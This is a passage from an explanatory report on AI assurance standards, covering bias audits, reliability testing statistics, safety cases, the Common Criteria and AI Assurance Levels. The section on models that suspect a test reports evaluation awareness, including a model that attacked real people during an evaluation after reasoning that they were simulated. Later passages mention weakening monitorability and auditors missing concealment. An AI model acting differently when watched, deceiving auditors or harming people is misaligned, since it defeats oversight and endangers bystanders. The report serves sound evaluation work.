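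The calculation can also miss disparities at the top of a ranking. If a tool produces scores, the city's rules require a comparison of how often members of each group score above the median. Suppose 300 women and 300 men apply, and 150 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the recruiter reads only the top 40 applications and 30 of those are from men, a man is three times as likely as a woman to have his application read. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability or age.

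Wright and colleagues (2024) sent 155 student investigators to check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, though they may have missed some. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Any of the 95% of employers with no audit on their website might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have decided that their recruiters' involvement means the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which it is.

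A later official review suggests that enforcement was a large part of the problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law relies mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Applicants are poorly placed to complain, because those who receive no notice may not know that software was involved.

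We can't tell from this evidence whether bias audits make hiring tools fairer. To find out, researchers would need impact ratios from the same tools over several years, along with figures for unaudited tools. Published audits may also be skewed toward favorable results, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. New York's experience shows that when a law requires employers to publish audits but sets no pass mark and is rarely enforced, very few audits may be published.

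### What a study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need

The large AI companies announced their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates only in late 2024 and 2025, so any study of their results has at most a couple of years of data. Potoski and Prakash measured compliance four to five years after ISO 14001 launched and had only 151 certified plants.

Time alone won't solve the problem, because hiring software has no equivalent of the compliance records Potoski and Prakash used, which the government had been keeping since before ISO 14001 existed. Someone would have to run the tools of certified and uncertified providers on the same applications, ideally before and after certification, and measure the gap each time. A large customer or a regulator could also pay to certify a randomly chosen half of a group of willing providers. If the gap then shrank more in that half, employers would have a much better reason to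 ask for the certificate.

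## How far testing can support a claim of safety

An employer could ask the provider to show through testing that the tool seldom fails, instead of relying on a certificate. A standard could require this by setting a maximum failure rate and a level of confidence. An assessor could check such a requirement, but no provider could run enough tests to meet it if the maximum failure rate were very low.

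### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the ranking company wants to show that its software rarely loses an application, for example because it can't read the file. If the software loses each application with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it loses none of n applications is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean run of tests never proves that p is zero, but it makes high values of p implausible. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with the result is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

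(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, for example, the company can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%. Solving for n gives the number of clean tests that a claim needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Vacancies needed, at 600 applicants each |
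|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than 1 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50 |
| At most 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 5,000 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such test runs would come out clean. It doesn't mean that this tool has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

If the software loses one application during testing and the company leaves the fault in place, it needs about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995 to support a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the company fixes the fault, it is testing a new version and, strictly speaking, has to start counting again.

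Software can process three million CVs fairly quickly, but someone has to check the results. A lost file is easy to spot. Checking whether the tool passed over a qualified person, however, might take two recruiters five minutes each per application. For three million applications, that adds up to 500,000 hours, or roughly 300 years of full-time work for one person.

Testing is much better at supporting claims about common failures than rare ones. A test on ten thousand qualified applicants can measure a gap between women and men to within about two percentage points, but it can't show that a failure happens less than once in a million applications.

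### The assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes independent trials, test cases that represent real use, and a system that stays the same. All three assumptions tend to fail for AI systems.

A set of 3,000 applications may contain far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Suppose the company generates its test CVs from 30 page layouts, and the layout determines whether the software can read a file. The company has then tested only 30 independent cases, so a test with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the software fails on at most 9.5% of layouts. Running the same CV many times doesn't solve this. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Repeated runs therefore show how much the software's output varies on one CV, but not how it treats other CVs.

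The test cases also have to resemble the cases the tool will handle. Suppose the tool loses one in 10,000 CVs from office workers and one in 50 from nurses who trained abroad. If those nurses make up 1% of the test set, the test's overall failure rate is about 0.03%. If an employer then uses the tool where they make up 40% of applicants, the rate is about 0.8%, or 27 times as high, although the tool hasn't changed. Applicants can also learn which words score well and adapt their CVs, and then last year's CVs are no longer a good sample of this year's.

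The requirement that the system stay the same is hard to meet for a company that updates its model every month. The old results may still be relevant, but the company needs a reason to think the update didn't affect the failure in question. Engineers can make a test repeatable by fixing the software version, the hardware and the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). But Bisconti and Galisai note that this setup often doesn't reproduce production conditions, where loads vary and models change.

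### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A tester running one copy of a system that just met this limit would expect to wait ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

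Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. The first is to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. They fitted a curve to those figures and calculated that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the program met the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

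A developer can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that a team could test for 100 years without seeing a coincident failure and still overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold. Similarly, a company that uses one AI model to check another can't assume that their failures are independent, especially if both learned from similar data.

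Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in 1993 using a different calculation. Suppose an observer starts with no view about a system's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For a 95% chance of lasting another 1,000, it would need to have run for 19,000 hours without failure. An observer with good reasons from outside the test to expect reliability could claim more. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

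These results concern extremely low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. Hiring software is closer to that case than to a flight controller, although recruiters need time to judge the results, which removes much of the advantage.

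### How IEC 61508 deals with the problem

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, which covers equipment such as the emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that works continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of this table applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

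| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed at 95% confidence, with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

Engineers can still use such numbers for random hardware failures, because they know the failure rates from large numbers of similar parts. Suppose a shutdown relay that is needed only in an emergency develops hidden faults at a rate of two per million hours, and the plant tests it once a year (every 8,760 hours). On average, a fault will have been present for half that interval when a test finds it. The chance that the relay fails when the plant needs it is therefore about 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.9%, which is within the SIL 2 range for equipment of this kind.

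Unlike wear in a relay, a design fault is present from the first day, and no table of past failures gives its rate. If a programmer reverses a condition, every copy of the program has the same fault. For these faults, IEC 61508 recommends development techniques such as structured design, code reviews and certain kinds of testing, and it recommends more of them, more strongly, at higher safety integrity levels. Developers may use other techniques but have to justify the choice.

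This is again the procedural argument, which assumes that software built with these techniques has few dangerous faults. Industry experience supports that assumption to some extent, but no SIL 4 software has run for 34,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but Part 7 notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

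Most failures of an AI model are closer to the reversed condition than to the worn relay, because every copy of the model has learned the same mistake. But the usual techniques assume that people wrote the program and other people can read it. A reviewer who can follow a hundred lines of code would learn very little from reading a hundred million learned weights.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 Technical Report, addresses this mismatch by sorting AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can apply existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, they can't fully apply those standards, but they can use other methods to cover the gaps. In Class III, nobody has yet identified suitable methods. The report also considers how the system uses the AI. If a neural network adjusts the pressure in a vessel and a conventional relay cuts the power above a fixed limit, the safety claim can rest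 mainly on the relay. A ranking company could apply the same idea by sending a recruiter every file that its software can't read.

The report's companion, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Neither document gives developers a way to prove by testing alone that a neural network meets the SIL 4 target.

### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because they have produced far more evidence from real use than most AI systems have. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles these cars would need to drive to show that they match or beat American human drivers. For the first row of the table below, they used the formula derived above, treating each mile as a trial. The other two rows allow for failures and use different formulas, which approximate how much the number of failures would vary by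 chance.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the improvement) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

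Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The objection is fair, but a larger fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles, and a developer can hardly put 100,000 cars on the road before deciding whether they are safe enough to be there.

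By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. That is almost the 275 million miles given as the lowest requirement for deaths, but that requirement assumes no fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame for stopping, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was merely hit. If this crash counts and is the only one, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

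Waymo reports that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. It also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, because crash rates vary greatly from place to place.

For less severe harm, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, with about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction would still be about 85% or more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed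 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The assumptions behind the formula still limit what these figures show. Waymo's main results combine many software releases, so they describe average performance across those releases rather than that of the current version. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. A standard that accepted the mileage as proof that a new version is safe in a snowy city would rest on the assumption that neither the new software nor the snow affects safety.

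The evidence also arrives only after deployment, because measuring how often a car crashes without a driver requires sending it out without one. Other road users bear the risk while the data accumulate. Waymo calls these data "retrospective validation" and bases its decision to release a version on internal tests and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Simulation can provide earlier evidence. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but a simulation covers only the crashes that someone chose to reconstruct, with other drivers behaving as the simulator predicts.

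Hiring software would be harder to study this way. A crash leaves a police report and a damaged car, but there is almost no evidence of the mistake when the software ranks a qualified applicant 300th.

### Models that suspect a test

An important advantage of evidence from use is that the system isn't being tested. Testers normally assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is evaluating it. That was false of Volkswagen diesel cars that the company had programmed to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Advanced AI models can come to identify a situation as a likely test even if nobody programmed them to.

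The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests powerful models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a recent model often considered that it might be under evaluation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Test evidence can be much weaker when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 trials but suspects a test in 2,700 of them. If it might behave differently when it suspects nothing, only the other 300 trials are evidence of how it would behave then. They support an upper limit of about 1% on its failure rate in that situation, ten times the 0.1% that all 3,000 trials would support. The tester may not know which 300 trials to count, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

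A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, though. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, separates a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to act differently in one. Anthropic had examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

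A bad test result should be discounted less than a good one. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real. A standard could likewise bar providers from dismissing a failed test because the model thought it was only a test.

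A program that only scores CVs probably can't detect that it is being tested. But a ranking tool built on a general-purpose language model might detect that 500 applications differ only in the applicant's first name, and treat women and men more equally than it would in ordinary use. Testers can reduce this problem by using real applications in their usual mixture and hiding the ones they want to compare among the rest.

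### What a standard can still require

Bisconti and Galisai accept that test methods for AI are immature, but argue that standards can still require stable, comparable evidence. They define reproducibility as the stability of a measured property when conditions vary in a controlled way, so two runs of a model need not produce identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the seed and software version for a baseline measurement, then adjust the conditions to resemble real use and measure how much the result changes.

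Suppose the ranking tool runs ten times on the same 600 applications and finds between 33% and 47% of the qualified people, with an average of 40%. A provider that ran the test only once might honestly report 47%. A standard can require providers to run the test ten times and report the full range of results. It can also require a confidence interval, because even if all ten runs gave 40%, a test with only 60 qualified people would leave an interval of about 28% to 52%. An employer could then see that a competitor's 44% isn't clearly better.

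Stating the test conditions makes it harder to apply a result beyond what was tested. The report could specify the model version, the kinds of jobs, the source of the applications and any settings that affect the ranking. Bisconti and Galisai also suggest a scope statement listing the functions the tests covered and the interactions nobody has tested yet, with a schedule for testing them. An employer hiring nurses would learn from such a list that the provider had tested only office jobs. A standard could also require the provider to supply a packaged test environment so that an outside laboratory can rerun the tests more easily.

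All these requirements can use "shall", because an assessor can check whether a report contains ten runs and an interval. They show the limits of the evidence without prescribing a type of model or a training method, but they don't determine whether 40% is good enough.

Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai propose staged release, in which the provider gradually exposes more people to the system. The ranking company might begin with 3,000 applications while recruiters still read every file themselves. If the tool loses none, the upper limit on its loss rate is about 0.1%, so the company could expect no more than about 30 losses among the next 30,000 applications. If it loses none of those either, the limit falls to about 0.01%. The early stages still carry risk, but the company decides how many people to expose before it has more evidence.

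Staged release works only if someone notices the failures. A standard can require logs, a person responsible for reading them, and a rule written in advance for which changes in the model or its use trigger a new test. This oversight is getting harder for advanced AI agents. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

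The ranking tool is hard to test mainly because recruiters rarely read the files at the bottom of the list. A standard could require them to read a random sample of those files for each type of job. If they read 200 and found 13 qualified people, the company could estimate that about 6% of the applicants outside the shortlist were qualified, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%.

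## Standards that require a safety argument or a level of assurance

Even in a well-run test, the ranking tool may show only a small gap between women and men on 10,000 test applications but a larger one among the people who apply to this employer next spring. A standard can require the provider to explain in writing, with evidence, why the gap should stay small, so that other people can look for mistakes. Or it can set grades for how thoroughly an outsider has checked the provider's claims. Safety engineers have mostly relied on written arguments, while computer security evaluators have mostly used grades.

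### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets out what it must contain. The main claim about the system usually rests on several narrower claims, which in turn rest on evidence such as a test report or a log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the narrower claims and why these together support the main one. Whoever writes the case must also state their assumptions. The standard doesn't prescribe a notation, so they can use a diagram or ordinary paragraphs.

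A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false. If an employer's own figures show a 14-point gap, they are evidence against a claim that the gap is below ten points. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If all the test data came from banks, the tool may still treat women who apply to hospitals fairly, but the test gives little reason to think so.

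### A short case for the ranking tool

Suppose the ranking company wants to support the earlier claim that version 3 will keep the gap between the shortlisting rates of qualified women and men to ten percentage points or less in German office jobs over the next twelve months. (Whether this is the right measure of fairness is a separate question.) In the larger of the two earlier tests, the tool shortlisted 46% of the women and 50% of the men, which put the gap at roughly two to six points. To use that result to support a claim about the next twelve months, the company needs four narrower claims.

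| Narrower claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The gap in the test was at most six points | An independent laboratory's report | The company commissioned several tests and submitted the best one |
| The test applications resemble those that employers will receive | A comparison with last year's applications by age, work history and type of job | The test left out a group that the tool treats differently |
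| The recruiters who decided who was qualified judged women and men alike | A second pair of recruiters judged 500 of the applications again, without names | Both pairs distrust career breaks |
| The tool will not change in a way that widens the gap | Release records, and a rule that every update must repeat the test | The supplier of the underlying language model updates it without telling the company |

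If all four claims are true, the gap in use should be close to the gap in the test, and the four points between six and ten leave some room for error.

Suppose the test left out people who had been working part-time, and they make up 20% of qualified women in practice. If the tool shortlists only 10% of them and 46% of the other women, the overall rate for women falls to 38.8% (0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 10). With men still at 50%, the gap is 11.2 points. The main claim is then false, although the laboratory measured everything correctly. The company could repeat the test with part-time workers included, or narrow its claim so that employers know it doesn't cover these workers.

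The case also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. Someone who read only the laboratory's report, with its 95% confidence interval, would be too confident about next year.

### Safety cases for vehicles

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous products such as driverless cars. The developer has to define acceptable safety for its vehicle, argue that the vehicle achieves it and provide the evidence. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. It does contain long lists of things to consider, ranked from mandatory to recommended, and a developer that leaves out one of the more important items generally has to justify the omission. These lists help with a weakness of assurance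 cases, which is that developers can't address a defeater they haven't thought of.

Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims still hold once the vehicles are on the road. Suppose a safety case relies on the claim that the car detects pedestrians from at least 40 metres away 99.9% of the time. If the logs contain 3,000 late detections in a million encounters, the actual rate is 99.7% and the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt. The developer then has to improve the car or revise the argument.

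ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including driver-assistance systems. (A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, needs less agreement than an International Standard.) Older vehicle standards cover faults in hardware and software, and systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A neural network that mistakes a child in a costume for a litter bin may have no fault but still not be good enough. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements. The developer then argues, using evidence about the data, design and tests, that the component's remaining errors are acceptable. For example, if an emergency brake can cope with one missed camera frame but not five in a row, the argument has to cover runs of errors as well as the average error rate.

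Both documents require much more than a management-system standard does, because the developer has to justify claims about the vehicle itself. Neither specifies how safe the vehicle has to be.

### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

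Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended shorter cases, written in-house by people who know the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that authors would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raises a related but more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to show. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. Suppose the ranking company has six sets of test data, and its tool shows gaps of 4, 5, 7, 8, 12 and 15 points on them. An engineer writing a case for a gap below ten points may find good reasons why the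 last two sets are unrepresentative, and never ask whether the first two are. Leveson would rather engineers tried to show that the system is unsafe.

A standard can make these problems worse if the assessor checks only that a case exists. When ISO and IEC published the first edition of 15026-2 in 2011, they explained that it set requirements for the existence and structure of a case's contents but not for their quality. The ranking company could conform with a case that had a claim, some evidence and a bad argument connecting them. The case would then be an expensive addition to the procedural requirements.

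UL 4600 deals with this by requiring an independent assessment of the case's technical substance. The assessor must judge whether an argument is convincing, and two competent assessors may disagree. Such judgments fit awkwardly with the ISO/IEC rule that requirements must be objectively verifiable. But assessors can evaluate an argument's substance in practice. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, a problem that a reviewer would have missed by checking only that the report contained an argument. Anthropic planned changes, and METR wrote an updated review that took them into account.

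### Assurance 2.0 and the evidence for assurance cases

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who support assurance cases, try to answer the bias objection in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want authors to look for defeaters while building the case and to record each one with the response to it. Someone should also try to build a counter-case, which in this example would argue that the ranking tool disadvantages women by more than ten points. They consider the original case good enough when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. They accept that minor doubts will remain, but the authors have to write them down.

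They also want authors to weigh evidence by asking how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the ranking tool's gap is below the ten-point limit, and then reads minutes of a bias review. If 95% of companies whose tools meet the limit hold such reviews, and 90% of the others do too, the minutes should raise her confidence to only about 51%. If a laboratory test instead passes 90% of the tools that meet the limit and 5% of those that don't, a pass should raise her confidence from 50% to about 95% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05)). The figures are invented, but they show why a thick file of minutes can be weaker evidence than one test report.

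This answers Leveson fairly well, because it makes looking for problems part of the job. It doesn't remove the bias completely, because the company still decides who looks and which doubts are credible. A standard could help by requiring someone outside the company to write the counter-case. An organisation that represents disabled workers, for example, would probably find defeaters that the company's engineers had missed.

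There is much less evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. But the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of any later improvement came from the cases. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues read three real safety cases and found faulty reasoning in all of them. This partly supports the method, because reviewers can only find flaws in an argument that has been written down, but it is also worrying, because the flaws were in finished documents.

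A standard also can't easily require a certain percentage of confidence in the whole case. In 2017, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating such a figure and found that each could produce implausible results. An employer would learn very little from a required minimum of 95%, for example, if the company could reach it by choosing a convenient method.

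### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are used to evaluate the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. They separate what a product must do from how thoroughly someone checks it. A functional requirement might be that the product locks an account after five wrong passwords. An assurance requirement specifies what evidence the developer must supply and what the evaluator must do with it.

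The developer writes a security target, which describes what the product does, what threats it protects against and what the developer assumes about its surroundings. Governments and other groups of buyers can write a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, and ask developers to follow it. A laboratory evaluates the product against the security target, and a certification body reviews the evaluation and issues the certificate.

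The standard groups assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

| Level | Official name | What the level involves | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The evaluator tests the product and looks for publicly known weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer also supplies a basic design and its own test results | Basic |
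| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Tests cover more of the product, and the evaluator checks how the developer protects its work | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The evaluator sees a more detailed design and source code | Somewhat above basic |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a precise, structured notation | Moderate |
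| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The developer adds a mathematical model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer uses mathematical proof to connect parts of the design | High |

For the ranking tool, the ten-point limit would be a functional requirement. At a low level of assurance, a laboratory might send applications through the ordinary interface and measure the gap. At a higher level, it might also examine the training data and search for groups that the tool treats badly. The limit would be ten points at both levels, but the higher level would give the employer better grounds for believing that the tool meets it.

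### What a high level is worth

The Common Criteria are based on the premise that assurance increases with evaluation effort, meaning how much of the product is examined, in how much detail and how rigorously. Critics object that the assurance levels therefore measure effort rather than security.

The best-known example is Windows 2000, for which Microsoft received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro pointed out that the protection profile assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and casual or accidental threats. The laboratory had fairly thoroughly checked a claim that meant little for a computer connected to the internet. Similarly, a ranking company could obtain a high assurance level for the claim that its tool never uses applicants' photographs, and an employer who saw only the level might assume that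 the tool was fair.

A product evaluated at a high assurance level can also have the kind of security flaw that the evaluation is meant to find. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed that software from the chipmaker Infineon generated cryptographic keys that an attacker could break. Laboratories had evaluated chips containing this software at EAL5 or above. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

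The levels measure more than effort, because the higher ones require the product to withstand more capable attackers, and EAL7 requires some mathematical proof. A single flaw doesn't prove that the levels are useless. To know how much assurance a level provides, researchers would have to compare the serious flaws later found in products certified at different levels, allowing for the fact that attackers study popular products more. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the American evaluation programme had difficulty documenting its effectiveness.

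The American programme has since stopped accepting evaluations based on a general EAL. It requires products to follow approved protection profiles, which specify the tests for each type of product. For hiring software, an equivalent profile would list the groups to compare, the kinds of jobs to cover and the minimum number of applicants in each. An employer would probably learn more from a moderate check against such a profile than from a very thorough check against a target the provider wrote itself.

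### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The level describes how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

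The levels depend heavily on access. With black-box access, auditors can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access lets them see some of the system's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see all.

| Level | Time and access | Auditors and their independence | What the audit can and can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Black-box access to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team that discloses conflicts of interest | Finds glaring problems, but takes the company's statements largely at face value |
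| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Grey-box access, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Accredited organisations with varied income and limits on moving between auditing and industry | Finds negligence and favourable selection of results, but could miss long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Finds most concealment, but could miss extremely sophisticated deception |
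| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Finds deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but could miss completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the model under audit is the one customers use, and verify most or all of the company's safety case. A standard could therefore combine the two approaches by requiring a safety argument and setting the level at which outsiders check it.

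Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors," in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may comply when other software connects it to tools. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model easy to steal. They therefore want audits at the higher levels to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions. They also want a finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true.

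In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. A three-person company selling a ranking tool would probably struggle to pay for even AAL-1.

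The objection to the Common Criteria partly applies here, since months of work and depth of access are also measures of effort. The proposal is better in one respect, because it lists the errors that each level should and should not detect. Those lists are predictions, which researchers could test by planting known faults in a willing company's systems and records and checking whether AAL-2 auditors find more of them than AAL-1 auditors do.

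### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

No auditor can go much beyond AAL-1 unless the company opens its records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies, but the terms were quite different.

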